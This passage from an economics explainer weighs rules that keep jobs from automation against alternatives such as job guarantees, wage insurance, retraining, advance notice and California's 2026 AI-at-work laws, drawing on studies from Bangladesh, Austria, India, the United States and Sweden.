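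Ending the attendant's job frees labour worth *b* elsewhere, but the earlier sums for make-work left out *n*, the non-wage value the attendant loses. The country's net gain is *b* − *n*. If the attendant moves to another job at 15 an hour with similar company, *n* is about zero and the country still gains 15. If the attendant stays at home, with free time worth 4 an hour, and loses company and standing worth 6, the country ends up 2 worse off. So non-wage value can justify keeping a useless job only if the worker would otherwise have no job.

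For people in that position, *b* − *n* may be close to zero. *u\* = √uv* (2022), a paper on the best rate of unemployment, reports an estimate based on American service members' choices about re-enlisting. It suggests that what unemployed people produce at home, minus the psychological harm of idleness, could be worth as little as 3 percent of what they would produce in a job, or 0.60 an hour for a job that produces 20.

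### Keynes and the buried banknotes

Defenders of useless work often quote John Maynard Keynes. In his *General Theory* of 1936, he imagined the Treasury filling old bottles with banknotes, burying them in disused coal mines and leaving private firms to dig them up. He thought this would end unemployment and make the country richer. He added that building houses would be more sensible, but that if politics prevented it, burying the money would be "better than nothing".

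Keynes was writing about slumps, when people are out of work because there is too little spending to employ them. Suppose the diggers earn 100 and everyone spends 60 percent of any extra income on goods made at home. The diggers spend 60, the bakers and tailors who receive it spend 36, the people they buy from spend about 22, and so on, for a total of 150. In a slump, bakers and ovens are idle, so the country gets an extra 150 of goods. In normal times the bakers are already busy, so most of the extra spending raises prices, and the diggers have left other work to dig.

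Even in the slump, the digging itself adds nothing. Giving the diggers the 100 would have the same effect, and paying them to build houses would produce the same 150 as well as houses.

The argument doesn't transfer easily to machines. A law that keeps an attendant in a lift makes the building's owner pay a wage, but as Bastiat pointed out, the owner would usually have spent or invested that money anyway. The law adds to spending only if the owner would have hoarded the money, which is mainly a danger in slumps. In a separate 1930 essay, Keynes expected the unemployment caused by machines to be temporary and didn't propose keeping them out. But he thought people would need a little work to be content, and suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts.

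### Paid work against the same money without work

Comparing people who have jobs with people who don't is a poor way to measure the non-wage value of work, because depressed people find it harder to get jobs and a job also brings money. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, avoided both problems by running an experiment in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. The refugees can't legally take formal jobs there, and only 11 percent of participants had worked in the previous month.

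The researchers recruited 745 adults who were willing to work and randomly assigned their neighbourhoods to one of three arrangements for eight weeks:

- **Work.** People earned 450 taka (about $5.30) a week for about three days' work. Four times a day they walked around and recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all.
- **Cash.** People received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute survey.
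- **Comparison.** People received 50 taka a week for the same survey.

The researchers combined measures such as depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21. Cash raised it by 0.06, which is small enough to be due to chance. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread between people). A year of weekly counselling in the same camps had reduced it by 0.15.

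At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages, including zero. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing (the abstract gives 66 percent). The researchers then offered those people 200 taka to answer a short survey instead, but most of them, 55 percent of all the workers, still preferred the unpaid work. A week's pay had been 450 taka, so these workers valued the work itself at over 44 percent of its wage.

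Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the result to other places or kinds of job. The refugees they studied otherwise had very little to do, and the work was light and part-time, with a kind employer. Men seem to have gained more from working than women did. Women's depression fell modestly with either work or cash. Cash alone seemed to lower men's sense of their standing in the family.

The experiment also didn't test useless work, because the researchers told workers that aid organisations would use the records to plan services. They found little sign that this purpose, having company or keeping a fixed timetable explained the gain. The best explanation was that workers felt more valuable to their families, though the researchers couldn't test any of these explanations properly. If workers did gain for that reason, a pointless job might do as much good, provided the worker's family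 respected it.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Jahoda based her theory on Marienthal, an Austrian village whose one big factory closed in the Depression. She and her colleagues recorded what happened to the villagers in a 1933 study. One woman who longed to go back to the factory told them it was "not only for the money".

In October 2020 Austria's public employment service returned to the same place, now part of the town of Gramatneusiedl near Vienna, and guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more. After about eight weeks of training, some participants took ordinary jobs, usually with a wage subsidy, but most joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, childcare and odd jobs for elderly people. Participants could refuse the job without losing benefits, but none refused.

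Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to start work four months before the other. Before the later group started, the early group's income averaged €1,280 a month, against €888 for the later group. On a scale from 0 to 1 covering Jahoda's five benefits and money worries, the early group scored 0.68 and the later group 0.57. The early group was more active and felt more recognised. Its gains in company, daily structure and shared purpose were smaller and could be due to chance, and there was no clear effect on depression or anxiety.

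Kasy and Lehner also compared the participants with similar people in nearby towns. Over three and a half years, the participants spent 771 days in work, against 216 for the others. Short-term unemployment in the town didn't rise, so the scheme probably didn't take work from other residents. The scheme cost €1,092 a month per person, including benefits, while the state spent €850 on each unemployed person in the other towns.

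Unlike the refugees, these participants received more money as well as a job, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Only 43 of the 62 people answered most of the questions about well-being. The organisers fitted the jobs to people's skills and tried to make them meaningful, so this wasn't useless work either.

### Do such jobs lead to ordinary ones?

Make-work jobs usually don't lead to regular work. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed evaluations of employment schemes in 2018 and found that subsidised public-sector jobs did little for later employment, while subsidised jobs in private firms did more. The kind of work also seems to matter. In Stockholm, people the city placed in regular workplaces were more likely to have jobs later, but those in specially created outdoor jobs, such as picking up litter and clearing snow, tended to return to unemployment. *Reintegrating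 Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies and describes an exception.

In July 2017 Austria began paying full wages for up to two years for people aged 50 or over who had been out of work for about a year or more. Nearly half of the jobs were in health and social work. Ahammer and colleagues compared unemployed people on either side of the age limit. Those above it were about 7.5 percentage points more likely to take part. Four years after the start, when all the subsidies had ended, the scheme had raised participants' chance of having an ordinary job by 43 percentage points. That estimate is less solid than it looks because it is scaled up from a gap of only about 3 points between everyone above and everyone below the limit. About half of the participants who went on to ordinary jobs stayed with the same employer. The state recovered roughly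 68 percent of the cost within four years. Most of this did not require the full two years of subsidy, since people who stayed longer than about 16 months did no better.

Make-work is more like the litter-picking than the health jobs. A worker who spends years beside a machine that needs no attention learns little that another employer would pay for.

### India's public works and private wages

India promises rural households up to 100 days of paid public work a year. *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) studies a reform that made the scheme run better. Officials introduced the reform earlier in some areas, chosen at random, than in others, and the areas had 19 million people in total.

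The reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14 percent and reduced poverty by 26 percent. Only 14 percent of the extra income came from the scheme. The rest came from private employers, who paid higher wages and hired more people.

Employers may hire more people at a higher wage where a few landowners employ most of a village. Suppose a landowner pays ten workers 100 rupees a day and would have to offer 105 to attract an eleventh. All eleven would then want 105, so the extra worker costs 105 + (10 × 5) = 155. If that worker would produce only 130 rupees' worth, the landowner doesn't hire. If the public scheme pays 105, the landowner has to pay the first ten 105 anyway to keep them, so the eleventh costs just 105 and is worth hiring. Consistent with this, employment rose more in villages where fewer people owned the land, and Muralidharan and colleagues found that the returns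 to land fell.

A public job can help people who never take it, even if its output is worth little, because they can threaten to leave a bad employer for it. A rule that protects existing attendants gives other workers much less bargaining power, since those jobs are already taken.

### People who think their own job is useless

The anthropologist David Graeber argued in a 2013 essay and later in his book *Bullshit Jobs* that huge numbers of people do work they secretly believe nobody needs. His examples included lift attendants.

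Surveys suggest that useless jobs are less common than Graeber thought. In *Socially Useless Jobs*, Dur and Van Lent used 2015 answers from more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries. About 8 percent disagreed that their job was useful to society, 17 percent were neutral and the rest mostly agreed. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, put the share who thought their job was not useful at about one in twenty in the European Union. A 2015 YouGov poll found 37 percent in Britain, but it asked about a "meaningful contribution to the world", which many people with useful jobs might hesitate to claim. Graeber has some support from the sociologist Simon Walo's study of 1,811 American workers, described in PsyPost's *New research validates bullshit jobs theory* (2023).

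The evidence better supports Graeber's claim that useless jobs harm the people who do them. Dur and Van Lent found that, among workers who cared about being useful, those who thought their job useless were 0.45 standard deviations less satisfied, even after adjusting for pay and other job features. Job security makes about as large a difference. Gloomy people may rate everything low, which would exaggerate the link. Brendan Burchell, one of Soffia's co-authors, told the University of Cambridge that Graeber may have been "way off the mark" on how common such jobs are but was right to connect people's attitudes to their jobs with their mental health.

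Dur and Van Lent also cite a 2008 experiment in which Dan Ariely and colleagues paid people to build Lego figures, paying less for each successive figure. People built about eleven on average when the researchers kept the finished figures, but about seven when the researchers took each one apart in front of them, although the pay schedule was the same.

Not all protected jobs are useless in this sense, which depends on the worker's own opinion. A petrol pump attendant who helps elderly drivers may feel useful all day, whatever economists think of the rule protecting the job. A railway fireman on a diesel engine presumably had more doubts. Dur and Van Lent did not find that more workers felt their jobs were useless in countries with stricter dismissal laws, but those laws cover ordinary jobs as well as make-work. The result also used several years of data, and in their *Corrigendum* they report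 coding errors that affected some comparisons over time but not the 2015 figures.

None of these surveys compares people in useless jobs with unemployed people. A dull job that seems pointless may still be better than unemployment.

### Creating a job and forbidding a machine

Defenders of job-preservation rules often cite evidence that work is good for the unemployed, but creating a job for someone who has none is a different policy from banning a machine to protect an existing job.

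| | Creating a job | Forbidding a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Someone out of work | Someone already in the job |
| What they would do otherwise | Often stay unemployed | Usually stay with the firm or find other work, sometimes for less pay |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The firm or its customers |
| What work they do | Whatever the organisers choose | Whatever the machine would have done |
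| Experiments described above | Bangladesh, Austria, India | None |

The experiments measure what work does for people who would otherwise be idle, but most people whose firms automate aren't idle for long. In the Dutch study of firms that automated, the average employee spent about 13 extra days out of work and lost 9 percent in earnings. If Dutch workers valued work itself at 44 percent of their wage, as many of the refugees did, those days would add a much smaller non-wage loss, worth about 1.6 percent of a year's pay.

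The loss could be very large for the few who never work again. A 58-year-old picker who loses the only job in town is in much the same position as the people of Marienthal in 1933, so the experiments do apply. They show that the picker needs a job, but not that it has to be the old one.

### Could the same money buy useful work?

Suppose the town allows the depot to use the machine and employs the picker to look after its parks. The parcels still get picked, but the machine uses 12 worth of resources an hour. The country therefore gains if the park work is worth more than 12 an hour plus the cost of organising it. If organising it costs 3 an hour, the park work has to be worth more than 15.

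Ending make-work doesn't require buying a machine, so moving the lift attendant to the park is worthwhile if the park work is worth more than the 3 it costs to organise. Almost any public work would pass that test. There is often money for it, too. The roughly $21,400 a year that New Jersey's drivers may pay for each protected pump job would cover nearly two thirds of the wage of a full-time attendant in a school or park.

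The reply is weaker when the machine is barely cheaper than the worker. If the machine costs 17 an hour, the park work has to be worth 20, as much as the picker earned at the depot. Keeping the picker is then probably the better choice.

It is also weaker for older workers in places without other employers. The encouraging Austrian results for workers over 50 come from people close to 50, in a country where long-term unemployment was starting to fall. Gramatneusiedl is near Vienna, and the 62 participants were about 1.5 percent of its labour force. A remote town that loses a factory with hundreds of workers would need far more useful projects, and people able to run them. The jobs in Gramatneusiedl paid the minimum for each occupation, around €1,500 a month, when the town's average wage was €3,308. A well-paid miner of 60 who took such a job would still have company and a routine but would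 lose most of the rent, and perhaps some status.

An older worker also has to believe that the new job will last. Austria's scheme for the over-50s was meant to create 20,000 jobs. Six months after it began, a new government stopped taking applications, and only 3,815 people took part. People already in the scheme could finish, but a worker who had given up a protected job for a promised place would have had neither.

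Such places could instead stop hiring and let the jobs end as people leave, as Maseko suggests for South African petrol stations. The 58-year-old picker would keep the wage, companionship and standing for seven more years. Younger people, who have more time to learn something else, wouldn't start out in a job that a machine can already do.

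## What can be done for displaced workers instead of keeping the old job?

A firm can automate a job while someone else helps the worker who held it. Governments have tried topping up workers' pay in new jobs, paying for training or relocation, and starting pensions early. They have also required firms to give notice before cutting jobs. Researchers have tested some of these measures carefully and others hardly at all.

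### Topping up a lower wage

**Wage insurance** pays part of the difference between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one. If someone who earned $45,000 a year takes a job at $30,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays them $7,500 a year for as long as it lasts. Workers get nothing from the scheme until they take a new job, so it encourages them to take one soon, even at lower pay.

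The United States ran such a scheme for people aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid up to half the gap for up to two years, and Congress capped the total at $10,000. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive measured its effect by comparing workers just over 50, who could claim, with those a few years younger, who could not. Nothing else about turning 50 should make people suddenly more likely to find work, so any jump at that age is probably the effect of the scheme.

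The researchers followed 76,500 workers who left about 1,000 firms. Their own summary, Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), reports that workers who qualified for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, or 26 percent, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from going back to work sooner, and the new jobs were no worse. The government got its money back through taxes on the extra earnings and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

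Those savings arose partly because the younger workers could draw extended unemployment benefits while they trained, which reduced the income they lost by staying out of work and raised the cost to the government. Where benefits run out after a few months, wage insurance would probably save less. The $18,000 also overstates what the workers gained, since they drew fewer benefits. Hyman, Kovak and Leive warn that under a much larger scheme, employers might offer lower wages because the government would make up part of the difference. Even so, few programmes for displaced workers have had such good results at so little cost.

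A Brookings (2005) proposal for wage insurance would have covered all permanently displaced workers who took lower-paid jobs, for roughly $3.5 billion a year. The Obama administration put a national scheme in its budget for 2017, as NELP's *Is Wage Insurance a Worthwhile Option for Displaced Workers?* recounts, but Congress adopted neither plan.

Most countries require severance pay instead, according to IZA World of Labor's *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* The firm typically pays a sum based on years of service, so a worker who finds a good job the next week gets as much as one with the same service who never works again. But the money arrives at once, and a later government can't take it away.

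### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The American wage insurance scheme was a small part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which covered jobs lost to imports or offshoring. Most participants got training and extended unemployment benefits instead. Workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether trade had caused the layoffs.

Some investigators approved many more petitions for help than others, and which investigator a group of workers got was largely luck. In 2018, Benjamin Hyman used this to compare groups that got help with similar groups that didn't. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. By the end of that period, they were no longer earning more than the other workers.

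A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department was much less favourable. Participants earned less than similar workers over four years, and the evaluators put the loss to society at about $54,000 per participant. The results differ partly because people who train for up to two years start earning late, which lowers their total over a four-year period. Hyman's comparison is also more convincing, because the evaluators matched participants with other unemployed people, who may have had better prospects to begin with.

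The programme never covered job losses caused by automation alone, so a worker whose factory moved to Mexico could qualify but one whose factory bought robots could not. Congress let the programme's authority lapse on 1 July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers. Wage insurance closed to newly displaced workers at the same time, two years before the summary of its good results appeared.

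### Training for a vacancy and training in general

In a sector programme, the training provider asks employers in one industry, such as health care or computer support, what they need. It screens applicants, teaches a skill that those employers recognise, and helps people get the jobs. Lawrence Katz, a labour economist at Harvard, and three colleagues reviewed the randomised trials in 2022 and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training, mainly because people got into better-paid kinds of work.

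WorkAdvance, one set of these programmes, cost roughly $5,000 to $7,000 a person. Year Up, which lasts a year and pays young people a stipend, cost about $28,000. For someone earning $25,000, a 12 percent gain is $3,000 a year, which would cover a $6,000 course in two years.

Most people in these trials had low earnings, many were young, and the providers turned away applicants they thought unlikely to finish. Nobody knows whether the same course would work for a 55-year-old picker with twenty years at one depot. The programmes also depend on local vacancies, so in a town with one large employer there may be no jobs to train people for.

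General retraining usually means a grant the worker can spend on a course from an approved list. In a randomised trial of the main American programme, reported in 2017, one-to-one help from staff with finding work raised earnings over 30 months, but access to training money brought no clear gain.

A newer and much larger study, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, is more encouraging. It examined 1.9 million spells of publicly funded training between 2012 and 2024, comparing trainees with similar people who had asked for help and received only job-search assistance. Among people from the occupations AI could affect most, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 in 2022–2024. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to moves into occupations less exposed to AI.

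Retraining to work with AI paid off less often. In the first version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues found that people who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less than other AI-exposed workers who took more general training. They estimated that workers in 25 to 40 percent of occupations earn more by moving into AI-intensive work.

People who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't, so some of the $3,000 may not come from the training. The trial avoided that problem, but it took place when unemployment was high. The large gains came when employers were short of staff, so both results could be right.

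Jobs that are less exposed to AI can still be taken over by machines. In a Harvard Gazette interview about the study (2025), cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives are common examples of highly exposed workers, while movers, packagers and industrial truck drivers are among the least exposed. Those last three are warehouse jobs, and a cashier who retrains as a packer to avoid AI could soon be competing with a robot.

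Many workers whose jobs are exposed to AI would manage without much help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations by how well their workers could cope with a change of job. Of the 34.7 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 23.9 million are in occupations that score above the middle. The paper identifies 3.3 million people as both highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs. Helping only them would cost far less than retraining everyone whose job AI affects.

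### Moving, retiring and slower cuts

Trade Adjustment Assistance also paid most of the cost of a move, plus a lump sum of up to $1,250, but few workers used this benefit. Marco Caliendo and colleagues studied similar subsidies in Germany and found that unemployed people who moved with help got better-paid and more stable jobs.

Whether moving helps a displaced worker seems to depend heavily on age. When a volcano destroyed part of an Icelandic fishing town in 1973, families who lost their houses were more likely to leave for good. Emi Nakamura and colleagues found that those under 25 at the time later earned far more than similar people whose houses survived, while their parents earned slightly less. A subsidy to move is therefore probably better value for a young picker than for an old one.

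Early retirement is the most expensive option. Paying half of a $45,000 wage from 60 to 65 costs $112,500, and the country also loses whatever the person would have produced. It suits people who want to stop working, like many of the older dockers who took their employers' money in the 1960s. Its effect on health is unclear. Researchers estimated that men's risk of dying before 67 rose by about 13 percent when Austria let older workers in some regions leave work early around 1990. But Dutch civil servants whose employer offered them early retirement were less likely to die in the following years.

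Advance notice is much cheaper. Sixty days' pay on a $45,000 wage is about $7,400, and the firm loses that much only if the worker does nothing useful during the notice period. In Sweden, many workers over 55 are entitled to longer notice. Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues compared people just above and below that age and found that longer notice led to better-paid new jobs, because people could search before the old job ended.

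A firm can also stop hiring and wait for staff to leave. In the Dutch study of firms that automated, about 8.8 percent of long-serving staff left ordinary firms in a year. At that rate, a firm that hires nobody loses 37 percent of its staff in five years and half in seven and a half. If the parcel depot wants to cut 30 of its 100 pickers, this takes about four years, with an average wait of two years per job. By the earlier figures, the delay costs the firm 32,000 per job and society 12,000. No picker loses wages, but some young people never get a job there, as happened in German factories.

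| Tool | Cost per worker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Up to $10,000, recovered through taxes and lower benefits | Good, for people near 50 |
| Sector training | About $5,000 to $28,000 | Good, for low earners who pass the screening |
| General retraining | Usually a few thousand dollars | Mixed |
| Long training with extended benefits | A loss of $54,000 by the 2012 evaluation | Mixed |
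| Help to move | Usually a few thousand dollars | Thin, and better for the young |
| Advance notice | At most about $7,400 for 60 days | Fairly good |
| Waiting for people to leave | Savings that the firm puts off | No test of it alone |
| Early retirement | $112,500 for five years at half pay | Replaces income, but uncertain for health |

Politicians favor general retraining far more than its record justifies. There is better evidence for wage insurance, but it has hardly any public support, perhaps because few people have heard of it.

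### What California's new laws require

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, presented them as a way to "win against AI taking over our jobs and workplaces" (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026), but the laws don't stop employers from replacing workers.

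California already made employers with 75 or more people at a site give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more within a month. Under the final text of Senate Bill 951, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automated technology is a substantial cause, the employer must now also give the number of jobs, the work that the technology will take over and the type of system. The notice must carry the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement". The state will publish summaries every quarter.

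The law covers robots as well as software. But a depot that replaced 45 of its 100 pickers in a month would not have to report anything, because the threshold is 50.

CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) sets out the bill's successive versions, which were much stronger at first. An early one would have required 90 days' notice for 25 or more workers, given them first claim on other jobs with the employer and protected them from dismissal without good cause during the notice period. It would also have made firms report when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. On hiring, the final law only orders a study, due by January 2028. The notices will therefore miss jobs cut by waiting for people to leave, which is the easiest way to cut jobs without a layoff. The study and the notices could still be useful, since an analysis for the California Assembly found that policymakers lacked reliable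 data on how far automation causes layoffs.

Senate Bill 947 covers software that manages people. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and if it relies mainly on one, a human must corroborate the decision (text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). The bill does not cover a manager's decision to replace a whole shift with robots. The other two laws restrict surveillance in workplace bathrooms and surveillance of workers' emotions and nervous systems. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

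Other California laws of 2026 do limit replacement, mostly in professional jobs:

- Clinics and hospitals may not let AI independently perform clinical work that the law reserves for licensed staff (GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026)).
- Lawyers may not hand core legal work over to AI entirely, according to Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).
- Staff at public schools must be natural persons, under a law signed in June (GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026)), and so must faculty at California State University, under one signed in August (GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026)).

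None of the 2026 laws described here keeps a picker, a cashier or a driver in work. *AB 1609*, which covers customer service, comes closest to protecting routine jobs. It requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer who asks for a person within 15 minutes, or to book a call within one business day (GovBuddy, 2026). The Communications Workers of America, whose members staff call centres, expects the law to help protect their jobs (CWA). It is a mild job-preservation rule that also benefits customers, and a company can comply with a small team if its software answers most questions well.

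### Five years at 55 and at 25

Suppose a 55-year-old and a 25-year-old each lose a $45,000-a-year job to a machine. That is roughly the wage implied by the wage insurance study, where workers gained $18,000, or 10 percent of what they would have earned in four years at their old pay.

The study also shows what the 55-year-old could expect to earn without wage insurance. If $18,000 was a gain of 26 percent, workers who didn't qualify earned about $69,000 over the four years, or $17,250 a year. The average is so low because many of them were out of work for long stretches. A fifth year at the same average would bring the total to about $86,000. Wage insurance adds $18,000 in earnings and at most $10,000 in payments.

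The 25-year-old has much less to lose. Displaced workers with one to three years in a job earned 3.4 percent less once they found another, according to a figure from the economist Henry Farber in *The Simple Analytics of Job Displacement Insurance* (2019). The new job would pay $43,470, and if finding it takes six months, the five-year total is about $196,000. The American scheme excluded people under 50, but it would otherwise have paid this worker half of the $1,530-a-year gap for two years.

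| Income over five years | Aged 55 | Aged 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No wage insurance | $86,000 | $196,000 |
| With wage insurance | Up to $114,000 | $197,000 |
| Old job kept by a rule | $225,000 | $225,000 |

The first two rows leave out unemployment benefits, which would increase the first row's figure more than the second's. The figures for the 55-year-old are also pessimistic because they come from people near 50 who lost their jobs to trade, many during or just after a deep recession.

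Economists often argue that compensation makes job protection unnecessary, and for the 25-year-old they are plainly right. The worker loses $29,000 over five years, while the firm saves $90,000 if the machine costs 60 percent of the wage, as in the depot example. A sector course might do better still. Even the smallest gain in the trials, 12 percent, would raise the worker's five-year earnings to about $219,000, and the higher pay could continue after that.

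On these figures, the claim fails for the 55-year-old, who loses $139,000. Wage insurance would replace at most a fifth of that. The firm's whole saving of $90,000 wouldn't cover the loss either, unless the worker valued the extra free time at nearly $10,000 a year. But Dutch workers who left automating firms probably lost only about 90 percent of a year's pay over five years. For this worker, that would be $40,500, which the firm's saving could cover twice over. Whether compensation can work for an older person therefore depends mostly on whether there is another job nearby.

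If the job is make-work, the employer saves the full $225,000, which covers even the $139,000 with $86,000 to spare.

A rule that stops the firm from buying the machine also can't guarantee the $225,000, because customers can still go to a cheaper rival, as Minnesota's iron miners found. And under the rule, protecting the 25-year-old, who hardly needs it, costs as much as protecting the 55-year-old.

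### People the programmes miss

Nearly all of these tools are designed for workers who are laid off and have an employer, a layoff date and a record of their old wage. A ride-hailing driver who loses a fifth of their fares to robotaxis has none of the three. An early draft of SB 951 would have covered independent contractors with at least six months' work, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) noted, but the final law covers only employees. The United States paid unemployment benefits to self-employed people during the pandemic, so it can be done, but the states had trouble checking what people had earned and lost billions of dollars to fraud.

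Informal workers, such as many market porters and cleaners in poorer countries, usually have no wage record, so nobody can work out how much pay they have lost. Help that doesn't depend on past pay suits them better. India's public works scheme, for example, requires people only to turn up for work.

Trade Adjustment Assistance was also slow. Workers had to wait for an investigator's decision before they could get help, and some would have spent their savings or taken a bad job by then. In Sweden, employers pay about 0.3 percent of wages into job-security councils that they run jointly with the unions. An adviser can meet workers as soon as they get notice, before they lose any pay. The OECD reported in 2015 that about 85 percent of displaced Swedish workers were back in work within a year, a higher share than in most rich countries. Nobody has shown how much of that is due to the councils,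 since Sweden also has strong unions and long notice periods.

American unions used to call trade adjustment help "burial insurance" because it arrived only after the job was gone. They also had reason to doubt that it would last, and it lapsed in 2022. A picker who gives up a protected job in return for such a programme has to trust every future Congress to keep funding it, while a Swedish worker relies on a fund that employers have already paid into and that the union helps to run.
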